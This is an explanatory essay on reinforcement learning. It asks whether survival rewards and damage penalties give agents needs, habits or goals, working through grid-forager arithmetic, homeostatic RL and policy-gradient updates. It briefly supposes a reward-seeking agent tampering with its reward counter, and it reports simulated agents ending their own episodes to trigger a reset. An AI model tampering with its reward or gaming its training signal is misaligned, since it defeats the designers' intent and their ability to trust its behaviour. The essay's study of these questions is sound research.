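# Persistent preferences and goal-directed habits in agents trained on survival rewards and damage penalties

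## Survival rewards, damage penalties, and what counts as a preference, a habit or a goal

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a program or a robot, by trial and error. After the agent acts, a training process scores the result with a number, the reward, and uses it to change how the agent acts later. Designers usually base the reward on a task, such as winning a game or delivering a parcel. They can also base it on states the agent needs to keep running, such as its energy, its temperature or the condition of its body. This is a survival reward, and a negative reward for harm is a damage penalty.

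An agent trained on survival rewards and damage penalties may learn to find food and avoid harm. This behaviour could come from a stored response, a plan aimed at food, or a plan aimed at the reward number, though an observer will readily describe the agent as wanting food and disliking injury. The three can look identical as long as conditions stay the same, so an experimenter has to change something and watch what the agent does next to tell them apart.

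### A forager on a grid

One simple example is a forager that lives on a grid of a few dozen squares. At each step it senses its position, remaining energy and accumulated damage, then moves one square. Moving uses energy. Eating food restores energy and gives a reward of +1, stepping on thorns adds damage and gives −0.5, and every other step gives 0. When its energy runs out, the forager dies and the episode ends. Death carries no direct penalty, so the forager loses only the reward from food it would have eaten later.

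The forager's policy is the learned rule that turns what it senses into probabilities of moving north, south, east or west. Training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time, with later rewards weighted by the discount factor, a number g between 0 and 1. A reward counts g times as much if it arrives one step later, and g² times as much if it arrives two steps later.

The discount factor, g, can change behaviour that looks like a preference. Suppose food lies two steps away through a thorn patch, or eight steps away by a clear path, with a reward of 1 for eating and a penalty of 0.5 for crossing the thorns. Counting only the next meal, the thorny route is worth −0.5 + g and the clear route g⁷. With g = 0.9, the clear route is worth more, 0.48 against 0.40. With g = 0.8, the thorny route is worth more, 0.30 against 0.21. An observer might conclude that the forager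 on the clear path is more averse to injury, though both foragers have identical rewards. If the forager has energy for only six steps, the clear route is worth nothing, and the thorny route is the better choice for any g above 0.5. Below 0.5, the thorny route has a negative value, so starving scores higher than crossing the thorns.

Learners fall into two broad families, model-free and model-based. A model-free learner stores a value or a response for each situation and looks it up when the situation recurs. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth, and plans by searching through possible sequences of actions. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes the model-free method as replacing computation with memory. Looking up a stored value is quick, but the value summarises past rewards without recording which outcomes produced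 it. Planning can take account of new facts at once, but the computation it needs grows steeply with the number of steps. With four moves available at each step, looking eight steps ahead means searching 65,536 sequences.

### How a cue comes to be valued

Temporal-difference learning is a standard way for a model-free learner to build up its stored values. Write V(s) for the learned value of situation s, meaning the agent's estimate of the future reward from there. After each step the agent applies the rule

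V(s) becomes V(s) + a(r + gV(s′) − V(s)),

where r is the reward that has just arrived, s′ is the situation that came next, and a is the step size, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The part in brackets is an error: the gap between the old estimate and a better one that includes a piece of real experience. The agent does not need to wait for the final outcome. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates this with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive and, 25 minutes later, sits in a traffic jam expecting 25 more. A temporal-difference learner moves its original estimate towards 50 minutes there and then, before anyone has reached home.

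Suppose a patch of red leaves always comes one step before food, and each meal ends the episode, so V(s′) is 0. Suppose also that a = 0.5 and r = 1. The leaves have a value of 0 before any meal. The first meal raises their value to 0 + 0.5(1 − 0) = 0.5, the second to 0.5 + 0.5(1 − 0.5) = 0.75, and the third to 0.875. Each meal halves the difference between the value and 1, so after n meals the value is 1 − 0.5ⁿ.

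The leaves provide no food, yet the forager now values them almost as highly as a meal. Value also spreads to earlier squares. With g = 0.9, the bare square one step before the leaves gains nothing on the first run, because the leaves had no value yet when the forager passed through. Its value rises to 0.225 after the second run and 0.45 after the third, and approaches 0.9 with more runs, although the forager has never received a reward on leaving that square. A square that always leads onto thorns gains negative value in the same way.

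A model-free forager of this kind chooses between squares by comparing their learned values, so it will head for red leaves. This behavior alone does not show whether the forager has a goal or, if it does, whether that goal is the leaves or the food behind them.

### Preferences and new pairs

A preference is an ordering over outcomes that predicts an agent's choices, including choices between pairs it was not trained on. The untrained pairs are the most important test, because a forager that has picked berries over roots a thousand times may have learned only to turn east at one junction. If it instead learned about berries in one enclosure and roots in another, and picks berries the first time it meets both, a ranking is the better explanation.

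Reward numbers are a poor guide to what such a ranking contains. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of "7" gets its meaning only from the preference ordering it stands for. Doubling the forager's rewards to +2 and −1 changes every value but not the best policy. Adding 0.1 to the reward at every step, however, rewards survival itself, because a living forager collects the bonus and a dead one does not.

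Some orderings have no matching reward. Abel and Ho restate a theorem that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way of sorting policies into good and bad that no reward based only on the latest state can express. For example, the forager passes two bushes in turn, and its designer will accept passing both on the left or both on the right, but no mixture. For left-left to beat left-right, passing the second bush on the left must earn more than passing it on the right, but for right-right to beat right-left, it must earn less. No reward can do both unless the forager's state records how it passed the first bush.

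Choices between new pairs have pitfalls too. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* describes an experiment by Pompilio and Kacelnik in which starlings learned about four keys that delivered food after a delay. One context had keys with delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and another had keys with delays of 10 and 20 seconds. The birds met the keys one at a time and only later chose between pairs, including the two 10-second keys. A bird that ranked keys purely by delay would have no reason to favour either 10-second key.

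People tested in a similar way often don't rank options by average reward. In *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, participants learned about a poor pair of options that paid 0.1 or nothing and a rich pair that paid 1 or nothing. In a later test, they chose the better option of the poor pair, worth 0.075 on average, at a rate of 71%, and the worse option of the rich pair, worth 0.25, at a rate of only 41%. *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning* attributes such reversals to learning an option's value relative to the options presented with it. The people who relied most on relative values did better in the low-paying contexts during learning, but worse when the options were presented in new combinations.

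These people still have preferences under the definition, as long as a stable ordering predicts their choices. But *Action repetition biases choice in context-dependent decision-making* reports that, across 15 datasets, people tended to favour the options they had chosen more often during learning when these appeared in new pairs, and also overvalued them afterwards. Because repetition alone can look like a preference, a fair test of the forager has to equalise how often it has chosen each food and what else was on offer at the time.

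A preference is persistent if it remains after the reward that formed it changes or disappears. Whether it remains depends heavily on whether the agent is still learning. If the food is removed when the red leaves have a value of 0.875, an agent that is still learning halves that value at each visit, to 0.44 and then 0.22, which is the simplest form of extinction. If learning is off, the value stays at 0.875 indefinitely, as would any stored response, however mindless. Persistence when learning is off therefore shows that training left something behind, but further tests are needed to find out what.

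### Telling goals from habits

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, define goals as preference orderings over distributions of experience. For example, a hungry rat ranks its routes through a maze by how likely they are to reach food, and the same rat, when thirsty, ranks them by how likely they are to reach water. Many psychologists require a goal to be more than a ranking. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013), in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, use "goal" to mean an animal's internal representation of the outcome it is currently pursuing. Experiments on habit rely on this second definition because habits lack a representation of the outcome.

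Behaviour is goal-directed when it depends on what the agent expects an action to bring about and on how much the agent currently values that outcome. A habit is a response that a situation triggers and that does not change when its outcome loses value. Experimenters use separate tests for whether behaviour depends on the outcome's value and whether it depends on the link between action and outcome.

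The devaluation test measures whether an animal's actions depend on the current value of their outcomes. In the typical version that Mannella and colleagues describe, an animal learns to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. The experimenter then lets it eat one of the foods until it has had enough, and afterwards offers the lever and chain together without delivering any food. An animal that acts for the sake of the outcome now does less of the action that used to produce the food it is tired of. The experimenter must withhold the food because, as Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014) point out in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, subjects could learn the new association if the outcomes reappeared during the test, and the result would no longer show what they knew beforehand.

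Suppose the forager has berries two steps east of its starting square and roots three steps west, each meal ends the episode, and g = 0.9. Training gives going east a value of 0.9 and going west a value of 0.81. The forager then goes to a separate pen that holds only berries and eats there until it has learned that berries yield 0. It returns to the start with learning switched off. If it runs on stored values, its first move is east, because its time in the pen did not change the values of moves at the start. If it plans, it calculates 0 for east and 0.81 for west, and goes west.

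Feeding the forager until it is full would be a weaker test. If its designer had made food worth less to a full forager, training would have taught it one response for low energy and another for high energy. It could then turn away from food when full by using the second response, without any expectation about food. The test has to change the food's worth in a way that training never included.

Failure to adjust is also hard to interpret. *Hierarchical Action Control* warns that showing that an action is a habit is not straightforward, even with a clear definition. One reason is that the outcome may never have lost its value. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that this has led experimenters to mistake goal-directed behaviour for habit. Someone who has eaten a lot of a snack, for example, may still want to earn more of it for later.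 In their own experiment, which turned one reward into a monetary loss, the people who adjusted least also tended to be those who still rated the devalued outcome as more pleasant. For the forager, the corresponding precaution is to check in the pen that it has stopped choosing berries before drawing any conclusion from what it does at the start.

Contingency degradation breaks the link between an action and its outcome without changing the outcome's value. Suppose a berry falls half the time when a forager shakes a bush and never falls otherwise. The experimenter then arranges for berries to fall half the time whether or not the forager shakes. Shaking no longer raises the chance of a berry but still uses energy, so a goal-directed forager shakes less. A planner can do this as soon as its model includes the change. A model-free learner that keeps learning will also shake less, but only after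 repeated experience that waiting yields as many berries as shaking. An experimenter who lets learning run and looks only at the final behaviour will therefore miss the difference. *Hierarchical Action Control* reserves the term goal-directed for actions that are sensitive both to the causal link and to the value of the consequence, so a forager that passed only one of the tests would not qualify.

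Researchers who study people often use a two-step choice instead. For example, a forager might reach a fork where the left path leads to a meadow seven times in ten and to a marsh otherwise, while the right path has the opposite odds. The forager goes left, happens to end up in the marsh, and finds food there. A model-free learner becomes more likely to go left again, because going left ended in food, whereas a planner becomes more likely to go right, because that path usually leads to the marsh. Friedel and colleagues gave 18 men both this kind of task and a devaluation test, and found that the two measures of goal-directedness were correlated. The result is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

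The model fitted to the two-step choices gives each option a value of wP + (1 − w)M, where P is the planned value, M is the stored one, and w lies between 0 and 1. A person can therefore rely partly on planning and partly on habit. Dolan and Dayan report that individuals vary widely on tasks of this type. A trained agent could also combine the two, or it could plan in familiar surroundings and use stored responses elsewhere.

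### Four answers

What, then, does training on survival rewards and damage penalties leave in an agent like the forager?

One answer is that training gives the agent needs and wants. On this view, energy and an undamaged body come to matter to the agent, and it wants food and safety because of those needs. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* suits this view because it defines desiring something as expecting, in a certain way, that the thing will be rewarding. It looks for evidence of desire in how a reward system responds to predictive cues such as the red leaves.

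Others hold that reward produces only habits. Training strengthens whatever responses came before reward. Policy-gradient methods, for instance, make the actions that led to reward more probable. The trained forager can walk to the berries without representing either the berries or the reward.

A different view is that training gives the agent its own goals, based on whatever coincided with reward on the training grid. The forager might learn to seek food, or it might learn to seek a proxy such as red leaves and keep seeking them just as competently on a new grid where they no longer lead to food.

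Finally, the agent may come to seek reward itself, choosing actions that it believes the reward process will reward. Such a forager would eat berries only while it believed that eating them produced reward, and it would tamper with the reward counter if it believed that tampering would produce more.

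## The view that a survival reward gives the agent needs and wants

The forager on the grid earns +1 for every meal, however full it is. But food is worth far more to a starving animal than to one that has just eaten, and people who think survival rewards create needs and wants usually have in mind a reward for eating that also increases with hunger. The most developed theory of such a reward is homeostatic reinforcement learning, named after homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and other vital quantities within narrow limits.

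### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity the body regulates. Another point in this space is the set point, where every quantity is at its ideal level. The drive, D, is the distance between the two points, and the reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

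r = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose the forager regulates only its energy, with a set point of 10, and its drive is the squared distance from 10. At energy 4 the drive is 36. A meal of 2 units raises energy to 6 and lowers the drive to 16, so the meal is worth 20. At energy 8 the same meal lowers the drive from 4 to 0 and is worth 4. At energy 9 it raises energy to 11, which is equally far from the set point, so it is worth 0. At energy 10 it raises the drive from 0 to 4 and is worth -4.

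A drive of this shape also makes the forager cautious. At energy 4, a guaranteed meal of 2 units is worth 20, but an even chance of 4 units or nothing is worth 16 on average. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals avoid risk for this reason, since a rare large deviation can kill when frequent small ones do not.

Their general formula raises each deviation to a power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root. The example above uses n = 2 and m = 1, which keeps the needs independent. If n > m > 1, one need can suppress another. With n = 4 and m = 2, a meal that cuts an energy deficit from 4 to 2 is worth 12 to a forager with enough water, but only about 6.1 to one with a water deficit of 4. Keramati and Gutkin compare this with the finding that hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

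In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull built an influential theory of motivation on the idea that reward comes from reducing a need. Critics pointed out that money, or a light that predicts food, can motivate behaviour without reducing any need. Homeostatic reinforcement learning avoids this problem by passing the reward to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, so the learned value of a meal spreads to whatever precedes it.

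### Why maximising reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent with this reward collects the most reward by keeping its body as close as possible to the set point over time. Write D₀ for the drive at the start, D₁ for the drive after one step, and so on. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + g(D₁ − D₂) + g²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and then, one step later and multiplied by a further g, with a plus sign. Collecting the terms gives

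D₀ − (1 − g)(D₁ + gD₂ + g²D₃ + …).

The agent cannot change D₀, and 1 − g is positive whenever g is below 1, so the policy with the largest discounted sum of rewards also has the smallest discounted sum of drives.

Suppose the forager starts at energy 4 and can be at 10 after three steps by either of two routes. On the first, it eats early, and its energy rises to 8, then 10, and stays there. On the second, it crosses bare ground before eating, and its energy falls to 2, then rises to 6 and 10. With g = 0.9, the first route earns a total of 35.6 and the second 28.2. Without discounting, both earn 36, because the intermediate drives cancel and only the first and last remain, so the forager would have no reason to avoid the route that takes it close to starvation.

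Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of why animals discount the future. But the argument depends on rewarding the agent for changes in drive. A designer could instead give the agent a penalty equal to its current drive at every step, and the route through bare ground would then bring a larger total penalty even without discounting. So discounting is necessary for this reward to keep a body stable, but other rewards can do so without it.

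### Simulated agents with bodies to regulate

*On Reward Function for Survival* (Yoshida, 2016) defines the reward at each step as the logarithm of the probability that the agent survives that step. The probability of surviving many steps is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one, and logarithms turn this product into a sum that an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise.

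This reward matches survival closely but not exactly, because the expected sum of logarithms is only a lower bound on the logarithm of the survival probability. Suppose one action leads with equal odds to a state with a 90% chance of survival or a state with a 10% chance, and another action always leads to a state with a 40% chance. The first gives a better overall chance of survival, 50% against 40%. But its average logarithm is −1.20, compared with −0.92 for the second, so the second has the higher expected reward.

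Yoshida tested the reward on a three-by-three grid. The agent has a battery that holds up to 100 units and loses 1 at each step. One kind of object is food, which adds 5 units, and another is poison, which halves the chance of surviving the step. The agent doesn't know at first which kind is which. Survival is certain at a battery level of 60, 90% likely at 50, and 20% likely at 20 or 100. Poison aside, the reward is minus the squared difference between the battery level and 60, divided by 1,000, so it is never positive, even when the agent eats food.

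The agent learned to keep its battery near 60 and avoid the poison. Its median lifetime grew well beyond that of an agent acting at random, which did not survive past 25 steps.

*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar task for a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints. The animal has two nutrient levels, red and blue, each with a set point of 0, and it dies if either goes above 1 or below −1. Each red or blue ball it eats adds 0.1 to the matching level. Each level falls by 0.00015 per step, so the gain from one ball is used up in about 33 seconds of simulated time. The reward is 100 times the fall in drive, minus small penalties for tilting the body and for using force at the joints.

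This reward has no terms for walking or colour, but the trained animals walked to the balls and tended to choose the colour of the nutrient they lacked. *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* describes such a design as outsourcing the complexity of the reward to the body and its surroundings. When Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues weighted the blue deviation more heavily than the red, in ratios from 2:1 up to 16:1, the animals let their red level drift further from its set point.

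*EVAAA* (Lee, Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test bed, a three-dimensional virtual world in which agents regulate satiation, hydration, body temperature and tissue integrity (a measure of damage). The reward comes entirely from these four variables, with no separate reward for finding water or escaping a predator. Agents train on progressively harder levels and then face tests in unfamiliar surroundings. In one test they must choose between resources according to what they currently lack, and in another they must weigh a resource against the risk of injury. Training on harder levels did not reliably improve the agents' test results, and people did far better than any of the agents on the same tasks.

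Many of the same researchers set out the theory behind this world in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in August 2026. Interoception means sensing one's own internal state. They recommend that designers separate an agent's internal variables from its surroundings, let the two interact only through a boundary such as a skin, and derive the primary reward from the internal variables. Landmarks and food sources change from place to place, but low energy means the same thing everywhere, so an agent could use its internal state to decide what to pursue in unfamiliar surroundings. Such an agent would choose between goals according to its needs, as this view predicts. The uneven results on the new tests suggest that a homeostatic reward does not produce this ability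 by itself.

### From rewards to desires

An agent can need something without wanting it. A plant needs water, but few people would say that it wants water. Showing that a survival reward gives an agent wants as well as needs therefore requires an account of what wanting is.

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder has proposed a theory of desire that fits homeostatic agents well. On his theory, to desire something is to have a representation of it that drives reward learning. When an agent represents the thing as being the case, the representation contributes to a reward signal, which changes how the agent behaves later. In the homeostatic forager, the energy reading feeds the reward. On Schroeder's theory, the forager therefore wants its energy to be near 10 and values berries only as a means to that.

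Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment on thirst that supports the emphasis on representation. Thirsty animals readily pecked a key that delivered water into the mouth, but they did not learn to peck a key that delivered the same amount directly into the stomach, though both met the body's need equally well. Keramati and Gutkin explain the difference by computing reward from the animal's estimate of what the water will do for its body. The animal forms this estimate from taste and other sensations in the mouth, so water it never tastes has an estimated effect of zero.

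What the agent wants can then differ from what it needs whenever the estimate is wrong. Animals seek saccharin, for example, although it contains no calories. Keramati and Gutkin model very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus to its reward. If a meal of 2 units carries a bonus of 4, the forager behaves as though its set point were 11 instead of 10, and it overeats indefinitely. The same mismatch could lead an agent to maintain a sensor reading instead of its body.

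Schroeder's theory has more trouble with agents that have stopped learning. Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues fixed the parameters of their animals before testing them, so reward was not driving learning as the animals walked to their food. Read strictly, the theory implies that the animals lost their desires when training ended, although they behaved just as before. A defender could reply that desire is a disposition, and that the reward would still drive learning if someone switched learning back on. This reply fails if someone has deleted the reward calculation, as a developer might before releasing an agent. The theory is therefore most convincing for agents that, like real animals, keep learning throughout their lives.

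A rival account holds that an agent first acquires goals and that reward consists in satisfying them. Finishing a marathon, for example, is rewarding mainly to someone who set out to run one. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) mentions a related proposal by Juechems and Summerfield, that people set financial goals that work like set points. If the rival account is right, the number that the training process gives the forager is not yet a reward in the sense that matters for desire, and food becomes rewarding only once the forager has the goal of getting it.

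This account easily explains an agent that has stopped learning, because goals stored in the agent can stay there. It does not easily explain the beginning of training, when the forager has no goals but the training signal is already changing its behaviour. Something other than goal satisfaction has to produce the first goals, and in the forager the only candidates are its initial design and the training signal. The two accounts may therefore describe different stages of the same process, in which the training signal first shapes the agent's goals and those goals later determine what counts as success.

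### Agents with something to lose

Some researchers hold that things matter to an agent only if failure can harm it, and that reward and representation alone are not enough. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, name two conditions. The agent must be vulnerable, meaning damage can affect the sensors, actuators or policy it relies on to look after itself. It must also be mortal, meaning it can enter states from which it can never act again. In ordinary training, "death" returns the agent to a starting position. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an agent under these conditions of vulnerability and mortality has to care about its own state to persist, and that its condition then matters to it without anyone imposing this as a value.

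*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) uses a similar idea of vulnerability, in which a body becomes harder to look after as its condition gets worse. In one of the paper's simulations, two agents collect food on a field, and an agent whose energy falls too low cannot move. It then slowly starves unless its partner brings it food.

One objection to this view is that a health counter is just another number. If a programmer renames the forager's energy "points" and leaves the rest of the code alone, training will produce the same agent. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) replies that internal variables encode whether the agent can keep operating, whereas a score records how well it does an external task. The framework penalizes the agent for deviations from a healthy range, with a weight that sets how much the penalty counts against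 task reward. It suggests that task success may then be unable to make up for a severe internal failure. But a weight alone cannot guarantee this. For example, a deviation of 5 with a weight of 2 gives a penalty of 10, which any task reward above 10 outweighs.

A better reply is that the counter's effects on what the agent can do matter, even though its name is irrelevant, as the objection says. Suppose the forager earns reward only for food, as in the original example, but moves at half speed when its energy is low. With g = 0.9, a berry four steps away is normally worth g³, or 0.73. A slowed forager needs eight steps to reach it, so the berry is worth g⁷, or 0.48. Low energy delays every future meal and so lowers its value, which gives the forager a reason to keep its energy up even though the reward doesn't include energy. It would have no such reason if the counter changed nothing.

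On this reply, the forager has a stake in its body only because its body helps it get food. The same is true of a video game character that slows down when injured, and Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that ordinary simulated agents have a formal embodiment, because rewards change their policies. They regard embodiment as a matter of degree, since the simulated world cannot affect most of such an agent's machinery. If so, a robot that can wear out its own motors has more at stake than the forager, but there is no sharp line between them.

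How an agent treats death also depends on the form of the reward. If the forager's reward is the fall in its drive and it dies with a drive of 36, its total reward is the same as if it had stayed at 36 forever. If it instead receives a penalty equal to its drive at every step, staying at 36 forever would give a total penalty of 360 with g = 0.9, and dying would end the penalties. In one of the maze tests in *EVAAA*, some agents that could not find food ended their own episodes, having learned in training that this brought a reset. An animal that did this would lose its life, but these agents were using death to escape a bad position. The result supports Christov-Moore and colleagues' distinction between death and a reset. It also means that training on survival variables does not always produce an agent that tries to survive.

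Christov-Moore and colleagues are less convincing when they expect care for others to grow out of shared vulnerability over long periods. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, agents that looked after only their own energy did not learn to feed their partners, even when they could observe their partners' hunger. They did so reliably only when the partner's drive formed part of their own, with a weight of 0.5 in the first experiment. In the simulation set on a field, either agent might later need rescuing, but this mutual dependence did not produce helping without the added term. These environments are far simpler than the open-ended worlds Christov-Moore and colleagues have in mind, but in them the agents worked for what the designer had put into their drive, which did not include the partner's welfare by default.

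None of this requires the agent to feel anything. AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI*, a press release on the interoception paper, includes the researchers' warning against treating regulation of internal states as evidence of consciousness. Robots already monitor their batteries and temperatures, and no one supposes that they experience these states.

### An optimal policy and the mechanism behind it

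The most serious objection to the view is that the theorem shows which policy earns the most reward, but not whether training will find that policy or how an agent that follows it works inside. An agent could keep its energy near 10 because it represents 10 as the level to reach, or because it has stored a suitable response for every situation it meets.

Yoshida's agent on the small grid is of the second kind. It stores a value for each of its five actions under each observation. An observation consists of the agent's position, the positions of the two objects, what it last ate and which of 20 bands its battery level falls into. There are at most 38,880 observations, and so at most 194,400 stored values. For example, eating might have the highest value when food is underfoot and the battery is between 40 and 45. No entry contains the number 60 or records that eating raises the battery. The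 agent regulates its battery well, and it could turn away from food by a stored response alone, like the forager fed until it is full.

An agent can avoid death without representing it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that began 30 units from its set point and could move one unit up or down at each step. In a million steps, it never got more than 40 units from the set point. An untrained agent moves at random and usually turns back before it has gone far. When it returns to a state where it once moved in the wrong direction, the punishment it received there makes it less likely to repeat the move. The agent therefore stays away from extreme states it has never visited.

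An agent can act before its body changes simply because it has learned a response to a cue, so anticipation is weaker evidence of a goal than it looks. Keramati and Gutkin describe an experiment in which rats received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared, because the rats had learned to warm themselves when the cue appeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the response that had helped maintain the rats' temperature set point pushed their temperature above it. A simulated agent that learned only which response to make to the cue showed the same pattern.

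Defenders of the view can appeal to a principle from control theory, which Keramati and Gutkin cite, that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. But they add that the model may be implicit, and a table of good responses could count as an implicit model. A more promising defence uses the model-based version of Keramati and Gutkin's theory, in which the agent calculates how much each expected outcome would reduce its present drive. That agent represents outcomes and their current worth, so it comes much closer to wanting them. But the theorem holds for both versions, so the wants come from how the agent chooses its actions, and the survival reward supplies only their content.

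The builder of a trained neural network often does not know which kind of agent has emerged. For example, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues trained four-legged animals with blue balls that contained only the blue nutrient. In later tests, balls of both colours contained the same mixture, which was sometimes mostly red. Animals that were short of blue kept collecting blue balls even though they already had too much red. The researchers suggest that this was probably because of their experience in training. Suppose an animal's blue level is −0.3 and its red level is 0.1. In training, a blue ball would have cut its drive from 0.10 to 0.05. If each ball now adds 0.08 of red and only 0.02 of blue, a blue ball raises its drive from 0.10 to 0.11.

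The animals may have had only a stored attraction to blue balls, which took effect when their blue level was low. Or they may have wanted the blue nutrient and relied on a belief about the balls that was no longer true. The test cannot distinguish these possibilities, because learning was off and the network had no memory in which to record that the balls had changed.

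## The view that reward leaves habits and nothing more

The four-legged animals that kept collecting blue balls after the balls stopped helping them may have had only a stored response to blue. People who think reward produces only habits see this as the normal result of training. They think an agent repeats responses in the situations where those responses were once rewarded, without representing what they are for.

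### From the law of effect to habits without values

Thorndike (1911) stated the classic form of this idea, the law of effect, in *Animal Intelligence*. When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and those closely followed by discomfort become less firmly connected. Thorndike defined satisfaction by behaviour, as a state that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to keep. The length of the delay matters a great deal. He expected a cat to learn quickly to turn a button that opened its box after one second, but almost certainly never to learn if the door took 500 seconds to open.

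Thorndike denied that needing something helps create the behaviour that obtains it. On his account, a difficulty such as hunger is only a stimulus, and relief only strengthens the connection between that stimulus and the preceding response. For the forager, a low energy reading would be one more feature of the situation, like a bush to the east.

Under Thorndike's second law, the law of exercise, repeating a response strengthens it even without satisfaction. He claimed that the two laws account for all learning, including imitation and reasoning.

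Many later psychologists, among them B. F. Skinner and Clark Hull, also treated habits as links between a stimulus and a response. The editorial *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes this as still the most common account, in which repetition forms the link and reward affects how fast it forms. But researchers who model behaviour with reinforcement learning came to equate habits with model-free learning, in which the agent compares stored values. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig returned to the older idea in *Habits without values* (2019). In their model, a habit grows stronger whenever the agent takes the action, whatever the result.

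The rule resembles temporal-difference learning with the reward removed. Each time the agent acts, the strength of that response moves a fraction of the way towards 1, and the strengths of the alternatives move the same fraction towards 0. With a fraction of 0.1, twenty trips to the berry bush raise the strength of going there from 0 to 0.88. If the berries then become worthless, each trip still strengthens the habit, whereas the value stored by temporal-difference learning would fall with each meal.

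A habit of this kind cannot learn which actions bring reward. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* (Miller, Ludvig and colleagues) therefore pairs it with a second system that learns values from reward. In one of the paper's simulations, action A is rewarded half the time and action B is never rewarded, until the two swap after 1,000 trials. The value system soon favours B, but the habit system keeps favouring A long after the swap, until the agent has been choosing B consistently.

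There is good evidence for such a process in people. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) analysed seven datasets with 594 participants, most of whom learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each of several pictures. With only a few pictures, they tended to avoid wrong keys they had already tried. This avoidance disappeared with six pictures in four of the five datasets that included that many. The best-fitting model combined working memory with a slow process that strengthened whichever response was chosen, right or wrong. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) found that making a choice more often in training strengthened the habit in a later test, and that this kind of habit had little relation to measures of habit based on value.

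These findings challenge the view that habits are all there is. When Collins simulated the slow process alone on a choice between two options, it performed at chance. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports something similar in mice. A dopamine signal in one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, reinforced repeated pairings of sound and action regardless of value, but it could not support learning from reward without a second signal that tracked reward. So in animals, something that responds to outcomes has to select the actions that later become habits. In an artificial agent, the training algorithm can select them from outside, and the finished agent need not contain any values.

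### The update rule for two choices

Policy-gradient methods work in this way. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the original one, REINFORCE, for networks of units that choose their outputs at random. Williams remarked that "non-model-based" might describe his algorithms better than "simple", because they improve the agent's average reward without storing any description of how the reward comes about.

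Suppose the forager comes to a fork and goes left with probability

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ),

where x is a single adjustable weight. At x = 0 it goes left half the time, and at x = 4.6 it goes left 99% of the time. After each choice, REINFORCE changes x by the step size a, times the reward r, times the slope of the logarithm of the probability of the choice the forager made. The slope of ln p is 1 − p, and the slope of ln(1 − p) is −p. Going left therefore changes x by ar(1 − p), and going right changes it by −arp.

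Let left pay 1 and right pay 0. With probability p the forager goes left, and x rises by a(1 − p). With probability 1 − p it goes right, earns nothing, and x stays the same. The average change is

p × a(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0 = ap(1 − p).

This is 0.25a when p = 0.5, 0.09a when p = 0.9 and 0.0099a when p = 0.99. Learning slows down as the forager becomes more certain, even though the reward for going left stays at 1.

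*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that, for any number of options, the weight of each changes in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. With two options, the average change in x is ap(1 − p) × (reward for left − reward for right).

The forager keeps only x. Someone who read x from its memory would learn how likely it is to go left, but not that there were berries on the left or that they were worth 1.

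When reward arrives only at the end of an episode, Williams's version of the rule applies that reward to every choice in the episode. A forager that happens to circle a rock twice before finding berries becomes a little more likely to circle the rock. Useful steps become more likely than useless ones only over many episodes, because they come before reward more often.

### When the reward moves

Suppose the berries move once p has reached 0.99, so that going right now gives a reward of 1 and going left gives 0. If the designer has frozen the weights, the forager keeps going left 99 times in 100 for as long as it runs.

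If the forager is still learning, going left earns no reward and leaves x unchanged. About once in 100 choices it goes right, and x falls by 0.99a. The average change per choice is −0.0099a, compared with 0.25a at the start of training, so the forager begins to recover about 25 times more slowly than it first learned. A small change in x changes p, the probability of going left, by p(1 − p) times as much, so p at first falls about 640 times more slowly than it originally rose.

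If we treat learning as a smooth process with a step size of 0.1, the forager initially takes about 130 choices to go from choosing left 50% of the time to 90%. After the swap, it takes about 950 choices to drop from 99% to 90%.

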